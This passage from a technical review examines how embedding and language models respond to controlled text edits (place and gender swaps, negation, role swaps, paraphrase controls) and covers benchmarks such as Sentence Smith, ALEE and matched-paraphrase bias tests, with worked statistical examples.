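| Find reports of the same event | Score should fall | Score should fall somewhat |
| Follow a developing story | Score should fall | Score should stay fairly high |
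| Group articles by topic | Score should stay | Score should stay fairly high |
| Find parallels elsewhere or in the past | Score should stay | Depends on the parallel sought |

### Stating what the comparison is about

One way to avoid the ambiguity is to state the purpose as part of the task. *C-STS* (Deshpande et al., 2023) does this with conditional similarity, where people rate the same two sentences with respect to a stated aspect. The ratings often vary widely between aspects. Two headlines about floods in Lyon and Porto, for example, would rate high for "the type of event" and low for "the city". The dataset has 18,908 items, each with two sentences, a condition and a rating on a five-point scale. The task was difficult for both encoders and LLMs when the dataset came out. The labels are imperfect, and *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (2024) describes a search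 for errors among the 2,834 validation items.

Conditions would also make a swap test more informative. A researcher could change the flood's location from Lyon to Porto and score the pair twice, once for the city and once for the type of event. Only the city score should fall. If both scores fall equally, the model is responding to the edit but not to the condition. If neither falls, the model isn't using the city even when the condition specifies it.

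The instructions given to an LLM already work as a loose condition. Aksoy and colleagues gave Gemma the same documents with different instructions. The average rating for negated pairs was 81 with their own scale, which gives credit for shared topics, and 64 with the scale from the Semantic Textual Similarity competitions, where only complete equivalence gets the highest rating. Removing the descriptions of the score levels raised the average to 91. Because the ratings changed with the instructions, none of these figures alone shows whether the model gave enough weight to the negation.

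### Why both complaints can be true

Much of the conflict over names comes from different purposes. Goel and Reddy wanted a score for location, so the place should have dominated it, while Manchanda and Shivaswamy wanted a score for theme, so names shouldn't have mattered. The same cosine can therefore be too high for one purpose and too low for the other, and their results might not differ in size. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, two versions of a film plot with different people and countries had an average cosine of 0.706. Manchanda and Shivaswamy call this a significant deviation from 1, but someone who expected a low score could just as well call the texts "quite similar", to use Goel and Reddy's phrase.

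The kind of name matters as well as purpose. On the book summaries, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had an average cosine of 0.749 when only people's names were changed and 0.693 when countries were changed too. Across the 12 models with both figures, changing people's names lowered the average by 0.09 to 0.25, and changing countries as well lowered it by a further 0.02 to 0.07. The two experiments didn't use exactly the same summaries, so the difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of countries. Still, it suggests that much of the "name bias" comes from characters' names, which recur throughout a plot and are often the subjects of its sentences, whereas a country may appear only once, in a phrase such as "in Belgium".

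Text length explains less than it seems to, because the film and book summaries had up to 250 words and Goel and Reddy's model could read only about that much of each article. The edits differed in how many words they changed, but even that may not be enough to explain the large falls in similarity for plots. A cosine of 0.706 means an angle of about 45 degrees between the embeddings. Under the assumptions of the earlier dilution estimate, names would have to make up nearly half of the text to turn the embedding that far. Few plot summaries contain that many names, so changing them probably also shifted the vectors of other words, which the estimate doesn't account for.

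The triplets add to the contrast because they force a choice between names and plot, so a model fails if names have even slightly more influence on the score. A swap in a single article forces no such choice, and whether the model fails depends on how far the researcher expects the score to fall. Comparing the two complaints directly would require replacing every place name in a set of news articles, separately replacing every person's name, and reporting both changes in score on the same scale.

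## 2025–2026: generated sentence pairs for negation, roles and word meaning

Goel and Reddy's single pair and Manchanda and Shivaswamy's ten triplets are too few to show whether a model handles one kind of edit better than another. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used programs to generate thousands of edited sentences, each labelled with the change the program made. The edits alter negation, roles and word meaning, not places.

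These tests build on an idea from *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings* (Zhu, Li and de Melo, 2018). It is hard to say how far a similarity score should fall when a sentence is negated. "A rabbit is jumping over the fence" and its negation should still be fairly similar, because both are about the same scene. So Zhu and colleagues added a third sentence, with "hopping" instead of "jumping", and checked whether the model scored the original as more similar to this sentence than to the negation.

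Each of five tests used between 445 and 674 generated triplets, which people checked. InferSent, an embedding model trained on natural language inference, passed 91% of the negation triplets but only 2% of triplets such as "Lilly loves Imogen", "Imogen is loved by Lilly" and "Imogen loves Lilly". Simple averages of word vectors passed 13% of the negation triplets and none of those with swapped roles.

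### How Sentence Smith edits a sentence

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, wrote a program that edits a representation of a sentence's meaning and then turns the result back into text. It has four steps:

1. A trained parser converts the sentence into a graph called an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which records who does what to whom. For "The snake bites the tiger", the graph has one node each for the biting, the snake and the tiger. An edge labelled ARG0 connects the biting to the biter, and one labelled ARG1 connects it to the bitten.
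2. The program applies one of five rules to the graph.
3. A second trained model writes a sentence from the edited graph.
4. A natural language inference model compares the new sentence with the original. Li and colleagues kept the pair only if this model gave "contradiction" a probability above 90%.

A role swap exchanges the biter and the bitten, producing the foil "The tiger bites the snake". The test compares this foil with "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", a true paraphrase of the original sentence.

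| Compared with "The snake bites the tiger" | Same meaning? | Shared words | Distinct words in both | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tiger is being bitten by a serpent | yes | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| The tiger bites the snake | no | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

If s is the original, p the paraphrase and f the foil, triplet accuracy is the share of triplets in which the paraphrase scores higher:

TACC = (1 / |T|) × Σ I[sim(s, p) > sim(s, f)]

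|T| is the number of triplets, the sum runs over all of them, and I is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. A word-list embedding fails the snake triplet because it gives the foil a cosine of 1.

The table shows each rule applied to a slightly longer sentence, "The big snake bites the tiger". The program looks up opposites and broader terms in WordNet.

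| Rule | Possible result | Does it contradict the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The big snake doesn't bite the tiger | yes |
| Role swap | The tiger bites the big snake | no, both could happen |
| Deletion | The big snake bites | no, it follows from the original |
| Antonym | The small snake bites the tiger | yes, if it is the same snake |
| Broader term | The big snake bites the animal | no, it follows from the original |

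### What the contradiction filter keeps

The filter in step 4 therefore favours negations and antonyms. In Li and colleagues' example, "I'm happy that things are going so well", only the negated and antonym versions passed. The inference model gave a 96.2% probability that the version made by deletion followed from the original, and it labelled the broader-term version neutral. In the final collection of 13,193 triplets, about two-thirds of the foils are negations or antonyms, and fewer than a tenth use a broader term.

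The deletions and broader terms that pass are unusual examples of their kind. In one deletion, "The reason for the crash is not known" became "The reason for the crash was known", because the program removed the negation. A model's success on these foils is weak evidence of how it handles an ordinary deletion, such as leaving out the tiger.

Two people each checked 200 pairs and judged that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them. They found the new sentence less fluent than the original in 34% to 45% of cases, depending on the person and the source of the sentences. The check confirms that the foils are not paraphrases, but it doesn't show that each one differs only in the intended way. Some published examples also have altered names, such as the place name "Klingau", which became "Klanau" during an antonym edit, and the surname "Willetts", which became "Blankts".

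Accidental changes like these may make the test easier, since embedding models respond strongly to names. Passing each sentence through the parser and generator without editing its graph would show how much of the drop in similarity comes from parsing and generation alone.

### The wording of the paraphrase matters most

Li and colleagues used paraphrases from PAWS, which had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.90 with the originals, and paraphrases written by ChatGPT, which averaged 0.40. The table gives triplet accuracy in percent for five of the 29 embedding models tested.

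| Model | PAWS paraphrases | ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 95.5 | 82.0 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 91.3 | 70.5 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 93.2 | 55.7 |
| LaBSE | 97.3 | 55.3 |
| komninos (average of fixed word vectors) | 91.4 | 32.6 |

Averaged over all 29 models, accuracy was 92% with the PAWS paraphrases and 58% with ChatGPT's. The komninos model, in the last row, helps to explain the gap. It doesn't use word order, yet it passed 91.4% of the PAWS triplets, because a PAWS paraphrase shares nearly all the original's words, usually more than the regenerated foil does. With the ChatGPT paraphrases, the foil usually shares more words with the original, and the same model did worse than guessing.

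The ranking of models also depends on the choice of paraphrases. LaBSE, which was trained to match sentences with their translations, ranked first of the 29 models on PAWS but 20th on the ChatGPT set. A high triplet accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the word overlap of both the paraphrases and the foils.

Models scored the foil at least as high as the paraphrase in 31.0% of triplets with an antonym and 29.2% with a negation. The rate was 20.8% for role swaps, 10.3% for deletions and 8.7% for broader terms. These figures seem to be averages across the two sources, because weighting them by how common each edit is gives about 25%, halfway between the overall failure rates of 8% on PAWS and 42% on the ChatGPT set. If they are, the rates for negation and antonyms are considerably higher than these averages when the paraphrases are freely worded.

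To see how much the filter affected the results, Li and colleagues made another set from foils to which the inference model assigned a 50% to 80% probability of being neutral. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets (Spearman correlation 0.91), and average triplet accuracy fell only from 58% to 55%. This is good evidence that the choice of filter doesn't determine which models do best. These results aren't broken down by edit, so they don't show whether negation would still be harder than a broader term.

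The ranking agreed less well with MTEB, a large collection of embedding tests with a public leaderboard (Spearman correlation 0.54). Of the 29 models, cde-small-v1 ranked highest on MTEB but came 19th on Sentence Smith, while sentence-t5-large came first on Sentence Smith and 16th on MTEB. The two benchmarks measure different things. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that MTEB gives most weight to tasks with many datasets, such as retrieval, classification and clustering, so a high average is weak evidence that a model handles negation.

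### ALEE: comparing the edit with a translation

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, extended the method to more than 275 languages by editing only the English text. They took English sentences with existing translations and edited each one to create a foil, a similar sentence with a different meaning. For example, "The doctor believes the treatment works" became "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". A model passes if it scores the original as closer than the foil to the translation, which may be in a language such as Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh spoken in Switzerland.

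The texts came from three collections that cover 200, 61 and 275 languages. Michail and colleagues used all the rules except deletion. They checked 200 foils from each collection by hand and judged 99% to 100% of them valid. The table compares triplet accuracy, in percent, in the two studies. The ALEE figures are averages over 17 models.

| Edit | Sentence Smith | ALEE, 200 languages | ALEE, 61 languages | ALEE, 275 languages |
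|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 70.8 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 76.8 |
| Role swap | 79.2 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 71.1 |
| Antonym | 69.0 | 79.9 | 83.1 | 70.3 |
| Broader term | 91.3 | 79.2 | 83.2 | 70.8 |
| Deletion | 89.7 | not used | not used | not used |

Negation was one of the two hardest edits in Sentence Smith but the easiest in all three ALEE collections. In the 61-language collection, it was less than one point ahead of the broader-terms edit and was the easiest for only 9 of the 17 models. In the other two collections, it was the easiest for 15.

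Some of the ALEE texts are whole paragraphs in which the program edits only one sentence. In the 275-language collection, accuracy was about 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, as expected if the unchanged sentences dilute the effect of the edit.

Larger models did better within the Qwen3-Embedding family, whose average rose from 69.1% with 0.6 billion parameters to 80.1% with 8 billion. But LaBSE, which has fewer than 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 87.9%. The languages a model was trained on also matter. In the 200-language collection, average accuracy in a language had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the amount of text in that language in a common training corpus.

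### Why the two studies disagree about negation

The studies used mostly different models, but both included LaBSE. With the ChatGPT paraphrases in Sentence Smith, LaBSE passed 55.3% of the triplets, two-thirds of which involved negation or antonyms. In ALEE, it passed between 80.7% and 92.0% of the negation triplets, so the choice of models can't explain the whole difference in difficulty. LaBSE may benefit more than most models from the change of test, since Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025) found in *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* that models trained to match translations do best at comparing texts directly across languages.

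The choice of models can still affect how the edits rank by difficulty. Negation was the hardest edit for LaBSE in the 275-language collection and for one of the nomic models in the other two collections.

A more likely explanation is the text that each test uses for comparison. In Sentence Smith, the original is an English sentence that shares most of its words with the foil and may share few with the paraphrase. In ALEE, the original and the foil are both English and the model compares each with a text in another language, so shared words give the foil little advantage. The large gap between PAWS and ChatGPT paraphrases shows how much word overlap can matter. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports evidence that the strongest embedding models can separate reversed instructions from paraphrases when word overlap is equal.

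The two tests also require different things of an edit. To pass in Sentence Smith, a model must move the foil further from the original than the paraphrase is. In ALEE, the edit only has to move the English text away from the translation, and any distance will do. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| Test | Correct text | Negated text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence Smith | 0.85 (original and paraphrase) | 0.93 (original and foil) | fail |
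| ALEE | 0.80 (translation and original) | 0.77 (translation and foil) | pass |

Negation lowers this model's similarity score, as it should, but by less than a change of wording does. The model would therefore score poorly on negation in one study and well in the other. The Sentence Smith result is more relevant to a search engine that compares differently worded texts in one language.

The filters could explain why broader terms and negation swapped places in the difficulty ranking. Sentence Smith kept foils with broader terms only if they looked like contradictions, so these were probably larger changes than usual and easier to detect. ALEE also accepts neutral pairs, so it includes subtler changes. It rejects a foil only if each sentence seems to follow from the other, or if either direction has an entailment probability above 0.8. This still excludes many good examples in which the sentence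 with the broader term follows from the original, as "The snake bites the animal" follows from "The snake bites the tiger". Michail and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and chose the rule because it worked best in practice.

The mix of languages may matter too. Negation's leads were largest in the collections with the most low-resource languages, where models handle the translations worst. This could be a sign of a shortcut. The negation rule adds a negation only to the foil, so a model that gives lower scores to English sentences with "not" would pass without using the translation properly. A set with negated originals and affirmative foils would reveal this. But the 61-language collection also has longer texts, so the pattern may have nothing to do with language.

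The comparison text and the filter together seem enough to explain the disagreement, though no experiment has separated their effects. The most direct check would be to test the same models on the same foils, once against an English paraphrase and once against a translation, and report the results for each kind of edit separately.

### Training a model to respond to negation

Generated foils can also serve as training data. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) trained all-mpnet-base-v2 further on 248,000 triplets. They asked the LLM GPT-3.5 to rewrite each of about 31,000 sentences in six ways. Four rewrites negated the sentence, using "not", words such as "nobody", prefixes such as "un-", or a verb with the opposite meaning. The other two hedged it with words such as "probably" or phrases such as "not entirely clear". They then discarded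 rewrites whose spelling differed too much from the original.

The training brings each original a closer to a hedged version h and moves it away from negated versions n. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln( exp(sim(a, h)) / (exp(sim(a, h)) + Σ exp(sim(a, n))) )

With only one negated version, the loss is 0.74 if the original has a similarity of 0.7 with the hedged sentence and 0.8 with the negated one. If training changes these similarities to 0.8 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.51.

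The resulting model, HedgeMPNet, lowered the similarity of "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39. It raised the first sentence's similarity to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" from 0.78 to 0.85, so at least here it didn't lower the score just because of the word "no".

The table compares the model before and after this training. Higher is better on every test.

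| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR: match two queries to two documents that differ in negation | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR: search queries that exclude something | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| CANNOT: similarity ratings for sentences with negation errors | 34.9 | 55.7 |
| M3: negated and hedged medical statements | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| **Average of the negation tests** | **32.1** | **54.2** |
| MTEB classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
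| MTEB similarity (STS) | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| MTEB clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| MTEB retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| **Average of all 56 MTEB datasets** | **58.8** | **57.1** |

NevIR counts an item as correct only if the model ranks the right document first for both queries, so guessing would score 25%. The original model scored far below that, which means it usually put the same document first for both queries. After training, it did better than chance but still failed most items.

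The overall MTEB average fell by less than two points, and Truong and colleagues describe the general performance as competitive. But retrieval and clustering each fell by about seven points, which the average partly offsets with an improvement in classification. Someone building a search engine would probably consider the retrieval loss a serious drawback unless many of the queries contain negation.

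To find out which data caused the changes, the team trained separate versions on only the negated or only the hedged rewrites, and filled the missing places in the triplets with sentences from an earlier dataset. They tested general ability on 16 MTEB datasets.

| Training data | Average on negation tests | Average on 16 MTEB datasets | Retrieval on those datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1 | 60.7 | 48.5 |
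| Negation only | 55.6 | 56.3 | 30.9 |
| Hedging only | 30.0 | 61.0 | 48.8 |
| Both | 54.2 | 57.3 | 34.6 |

The negated sentences produced both the gains and most of the losses. Adding hedges recovered a little of the general performance. Retrieval may have dropped because a search engine has to bring together texts on the same topic, while this training repeatedly pushes them apart. As few as 10,000 triplets improved the negation results, and more triplets improved them further but caused larger losses elsewhere.

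A similar trade-off appeared when the team trained the 8-billion-parameter LLM Llama 3 on pairs made from the same data. Its average on the negation tests rose from 66.9 to 77.2, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4 to 67.1.

### Does passing the negation test show a general change?

HedgeMPNet improved on four negation tests from different sources, and Truong and colleagues found none of the test items in its training data. This makes it unlikely that the model had only memorised the style of GPT-3.5's sentences. The variety of negations in its training data may have helped. NegMPNet, an earlier model built from the same original model, learned from about 80,000 pairs in which most of the negations added "not" to the verb. It scored 69.4 on CANNOT, whose training portion it had seen, but only 18.1 on NevIR. On ExcluIR it scored 46.8, well below the original model's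 69.3. Testing NegMPNet only on CANNOT would have greatly overestimated how well it handles negation.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier findings that training on NevIR worsens ordinary retrieval, and that models trained on synthetic negation data can do well on one dataset without handling negation better elsewhere. Petcu and colleagues also had an LLM write queries and documents for two new negation datasets, but human annotators put the accuracy of the relevance labels at only 71% to 77%.

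However, training can carry over to new subject matter. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested models on statements from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of how categories relate, such as one being part of another. Training on triplets made the models much better at rejecting contradictory statements, even for ontologies left out of training. The new triplets had the same general form as the training ones, so this result doesn't show that training carries over to new kinds of edit.

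Truong and colleagues didn't test swapped roles or changed place names separately. Joshi and He's results suggest that training could even make the model worse at detecting these changes, because HedgeMPNet's negated training sentences usually leave names and places unchanged.

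## 2026: separating the effect of content from the effect of editing

The most serious objection to swap tests is that every edit changes a text's wording as well as its content, and either change could lower the similarity score. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, developed this objection through experiments on language models that answer medical questions. They propose comparing each edit with a rewording of the same size that leaves the content unchanged.

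### A gender swap and a harmless rewording

Yang and colleagues began with 919 exam questions that describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, leaving out those where gender was medically relevant. Swapping words such as "he" and "she" changed an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers to 14.9% of the questions, but rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone doesn't show gender bias. If the two edits had equal effects, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 27% of the time (p = 0.27).

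A 70-billion-parameter model did respond more to gender than to rewording. The gender swap changed 7.4% of its answers and the rewording changed 6.0%, a difference that is small but probably not due to chance (p = 0.04).

Epidemiologists call the underlying problem a failure of "treatment variation irrelevance", the assumption that a treatment has the same effect however a person comes to receive it. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that when this assumption fails, a seemingly single treatment has several versions that may affect the same person differently. A text can present a patient as a woman through "female", "she" or a first name. Changing the patient's gender requires choosing some of these words, so the measured effect always includes the effect of that choice.

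The equal flip rates support the conclusion that the smaller model isn't especially sensitive to gender, but they don't show that gender has no effect. The two edits may change the answers to different questions, and a gender swap that alters one diagnosis in seven is a problem for patients even if rewording does the same.

### Matching the size of the edit

A fair comparison needs a rewording about as large as the swap. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, harmless paraphrases changed 6% of a model's answers when they altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore made a separate paraphrase for each edit:

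1. Calculate the share of tokens that the gender swap changes in this particular text.
2. Ask an LLM to reword the text while changing the same share, to within half a percentage point.
3. Tell it how far off it was and let it try again, up to 50 times.
4. If it never gets close enough, keep the nearest attempt that doesn't exceed the target.

In a 58-token message from someone whose arms hurt after sneezing, the gender swap changes one token. The matching paraphrase also changes one, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one. For gender edits, 196 of 200 paraphrases came within the tolerance. Large edits were much harder to match. When the target was above 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases reached it. The rest changed too little, and this makes the edit under study look more influential.

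The flip rate is a crude measure because it ignores any change that leaves the answer the same. Yang and colleagues also compared the model's probabilities for the possible answers, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P and Q are the probabilities before and after an edit and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 when nothing changes and 1 when the model moves from certainty in one answer to certainty in another. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the flip rate records nothing and the JSD is about 0.02.

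For each text, they subtracted the JSD caused by the paraphrase from the JSD caused by the swap, then used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero. In simulations with known effect sizes, this test detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed.

### What remained of earlier findings

Results from an earlier benchmark, MedPerturb, suggested that changes to gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with matched paraphrases. They used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care, two Llama models, five measures and four edits: swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. Testing every combination of question, model, measure and edit gave 120 tests.

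Only 5 of the 120 tests remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none of the 60 tests on gender remained significant. With 100 descriptions, though, the tests could easily have missed a modest effect of gender.

A simpler control is to ask the same question repeatedly, since a model's answers vary even when the prompt doesn't. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did. In only 2 of those 14 did the edit have significantly more effect than a paraphrase. The drop from 14 to 2 may come partly from the different statistics the two tests use.

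To check that the comparison could detect a real effect of content, the team swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. Making the patient one year older had almost no effect on its answer to the same question, as it should.

The method also detected a small but real bias. The team gave Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the 32-billion-parameter model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Yet making the person female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "professor" to that of "nurse") by about 0.5. The log-odds varied so widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15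 to 20, that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer.

This effect was detectable because the test took the direction of the changes into account. Paraphrases raised the log-odds in some biographies and lowered them in others, so their effects largely cancelled, while the gender swap moved the log-odds in one direction on average. A test that compares only the size of the changes can miss this. That weakens another of the paper's results, a reanalysis of a benchmark on discrimination in decisions such as loans and hiring, because the tests used there ignored direction. None of the benchmark's 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase, even though one raised the log-odds of a favourable answer by a full unit.

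### Adapting the test to similarity scores

Yang and colleagues didn't test similarity models, so the version below is an adaptation and not a published procedure. Let A and B be two reports of the same flood, A′ the copy of A with a different place, and A″ a copy with a control edit that should not matter. If s is the similarity score, the swap lowers it by s(A, B) − s(A′, B) and the control edit lowers it by s(A, B) − s(A″, B). Subtracting the second fall from the first removes the original score and leaves

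d = s(A″, B) − s(A′, B)

The test is whether the average d over many pairs is above zero. Unlike the JSD, d can be positive or negative, so random changes tend to cancel out.

Changing the same number of words isn't enough to control for the effect of editing on a similarity score, because a word's effect also depends on the other text. A place name usually occurs in both reports, so replacing it in one removes a shared word. The table shows this with "Flood closes schools in Lyon" as text B.

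| Version of text A | Edit | Same place as B? | Shared words | Distinct words in both | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon schools shut after flood | none | yes | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| Porto schools shut after flood | place swap | no | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Lyon schools closed after flood | control, replaces an unshared word | yes | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| Lyon schools shut after flooding | control, replaces a shared word | yes | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

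A model that only counts words would have a d of 0.18 with the first control, and so would seem to recognise the place, but a d of 0 with the second. The control edit therefore has to remove as much word overlap as the swap does.

Ideally, it should also change the same kind of word. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of bias in emergency medicine, separates the effect of a patient's gender from the effect of changing a name by replacing, for instance, "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", another name common among Black women. The equivalent for places is a second name for the same city. If both reports say "Mumbai", changing one to "Bombay" replaces a shared place name without changing the place. Few cities have two familiar names, so most tests would have to use other shared nouns and accept that a model may treat names differently from other nouns.

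### A worked example

All the scores here are invented. Suppose the two unedited headlines in the table score 0.85, and moving the first to Porto lowers this to 0.78. Three control edits each replace one shared word:

- "flooding" for "flood": 0.84
- "deluge" for "flood": 0.82
- "classrooms" for "schools": 0.80

The average for the controls is 0.82, so d = 0.82 − 0.78 = 0.04. With only the last control, d would have been 0.02, which is why it is better to use several. The next table adds seven more pairs.

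| Pair | Original | Place swapped | Average of three controls | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | **0.835** | **0.780** | **0.810** | **0.030** |

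The swap lowers the score by 0.055 on average, but the controls lower it by 0.025, so nearly half of the fall would have happened anyway. The values of d have a standard deviation of 0.0227, and the paired t-test divides their average by its standard error:

t = 0.030 / (0.0227 / √8) ≈ 3.7

With eight pairs, this gives a p-value of about 0.004. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.011 to 0.049. With 100 pairs and the same spread, it would run from about 0.026 to 0.034.

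Pairing matters here because the original scores range from 0.76 to 0.91. A test that treated the swapped and control scores as two unrelated groups would have to detect a difference of 0.03 amid that variation, and would give a t of only 1.4 and a p-value of about 0.09. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired differences for the same reason when two models answer the same questions.

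Another test assumes less about how the differences are distributed. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) used it to check whether language models' bias scores really change when the bias test is translated. If the place had no special effect, each d would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore reverses the signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the real one. Eight pairs have only 256 combinations of signs, and three of them give an average of 0.03 or more, so the p-value is 3/256, or about 0.012.

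### Score range and repeated edits

Neither p-value shows whether 0.03 is a large effect. If all of a model's scores were divided by 10, the average of d would fall to 0.003, but t would still be 3.7.

The gap between the average scores of matching and unrelated pairs is again a reference point for judging the size of the extra fall. Matching pairs average 0.835 in the example, so an extra fall of 0.03 is 5% of the gap if unrelated pairs average 0.235, but 30% if they average 0.735.

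Cosine also changes less per degree when two embeddings are close together. Rotating one of two identical embeddings by 10 degrees lowers their cosine from 1 to 0.985. If they are already 40 degrees apart, another 10 degrees lowers it from 0.77 to 0.64. A swap can therefore look weak because the original texts were nearly identical. Applying the swap and its controls to the same pairs avoids this problem, but the problem remains when place swaps in one set of pairs are compared with date swaps in another.

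Repeated versions of an edit are useful, but they don't count as separate evidence. Moving 100 reports to five towns each, with three control edits per report, produces 1,500 combinations of swap and control, all based on the same 100 pairs. If one article is unusually sensitive to any change, all its versions will be too. The simplest remedy is to average the versions within each pair, as in the example. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem with paraphrases of a question by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

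How the controls are made also affects the result. Kumar reworded English test items by translating them into another language and back. Translating through Japanese changed the average scores most and through German least, partly because translating through German often produced the original sentence. A control that changes nothing can't lower the score, so it makes any swap look important.

### When the test finds no difference

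Suppose the eight pairs had averaged 0.005 instead of 0.03, with the same spread. The t-test result would not be significant, but the 90% confidence interval would run from −0.010 to 0.020, so the true effect could be zero or two-thirds of the one in the example.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) discusses power in language-processing experiments. Kumar measured the procedure's power by adding known shifts to bias scores, which run from 0 to 1. With about 360 items, the procedure detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of cases, 0.04 in 70% and 0.02 in 19%. Detecting a shift of 0.02 reliably would take about 850 items.

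The required number of pairs depends on the spread of d. For an 80% chance of detecting an average of δ with a one-sided 5% test, when the standard deviation is σ, it is roughly

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × σ / δ)²

With the example's spread, that is about 32 pairs for a δ of 0.01 and about 127 for 0.005, because halving the effect quadruples the number of pairs needed.

To show that the place has no extra effect, a researcher must first choose a range of effects too small to matter, such as −0.01 to 0.01. An equivalence test then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject averages of 0.01 or more and one to reject averages of −0.01 or less. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the range. With 100 pairs, an average of 0.002 and the example's spread, the interval runs from −0.002 to 0.006, so the test would pass.

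*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the narrowest equivalence margin its data support instead of choosing one. It notes that with more than 11,000 trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. With small samples, even a large effect may not be. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of when language models give in to users, only one apparent null result passed an equivalence test. That test used 196 items and a margin of 4.5 percentage points.

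Even a convincing d of 0 has more than one explanation. The swap and the controls might each lower the score by 0.20 because the model reacts strongly to any lost word. But d would also be 0 if each lowered the score by only 0.005, in which case the model hardly reacts to anything. The results should therefore include both drops as well as d.

### When reversals keep the wording

Comparing a swap with too weak a control makes a model look better than it is, while comparing it with a paraphrase in completely different words can make a good model look insensitive to meaning. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In the sentences Frias used, natural reversals had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06.

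An invented example shows how to separate meaning from overlap. The original is "Keep the office closed on Friday".

| | Similar wording (Jaccard 0.71) | Different wording (Jaccard 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Same instruction** | Keep the office shut on Friday | Staff should stay home Friday |
| **Opposite instruction** | Keep the office open on Friday | Staff should come in Friday |

A naive test compares the bottom left sentence with the top right one, so meaning and wording favour opposite answers. Frias ran this comparison on two tasks with nine setups of seven embedding models, for 18 combinations in all. The AUROC was 0.000 in 13 of them, where every reversal scored as more similar to its original than any restatement did, and at most 0.040 in the rest. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the models almost always rank a reversal as closer in meaning than a restatement.

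Frias then used all four cells and compared meanings only within the same column. The AUROC now ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with medians of 0.740 and 0.728 on the two tasks. Some setups were no better than chance, but most of the apparent inversion had come from the choice of sentences. When reversals and paraphrases both had high overlap with the original, the two strongest setups had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90.

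Even for the strong models, no single cut-off worked well. The best cosine cut-off for separating the same instruction from the opposite one differed between the two columns by a median of 0.26. A score of 0.80 might therefore mean that two texts agree if their wording differs, but disagree if their wording is similar.

The study is small. Frias is its only author, each cell has ten pairs per task, and one annotator labelled the pairs. A single language model generated the sentences, which are mostly short software and clinical instructions. Most of the confidence intervals for individual columns include chance level, so the general pattern is better supported than the ranking of the models.

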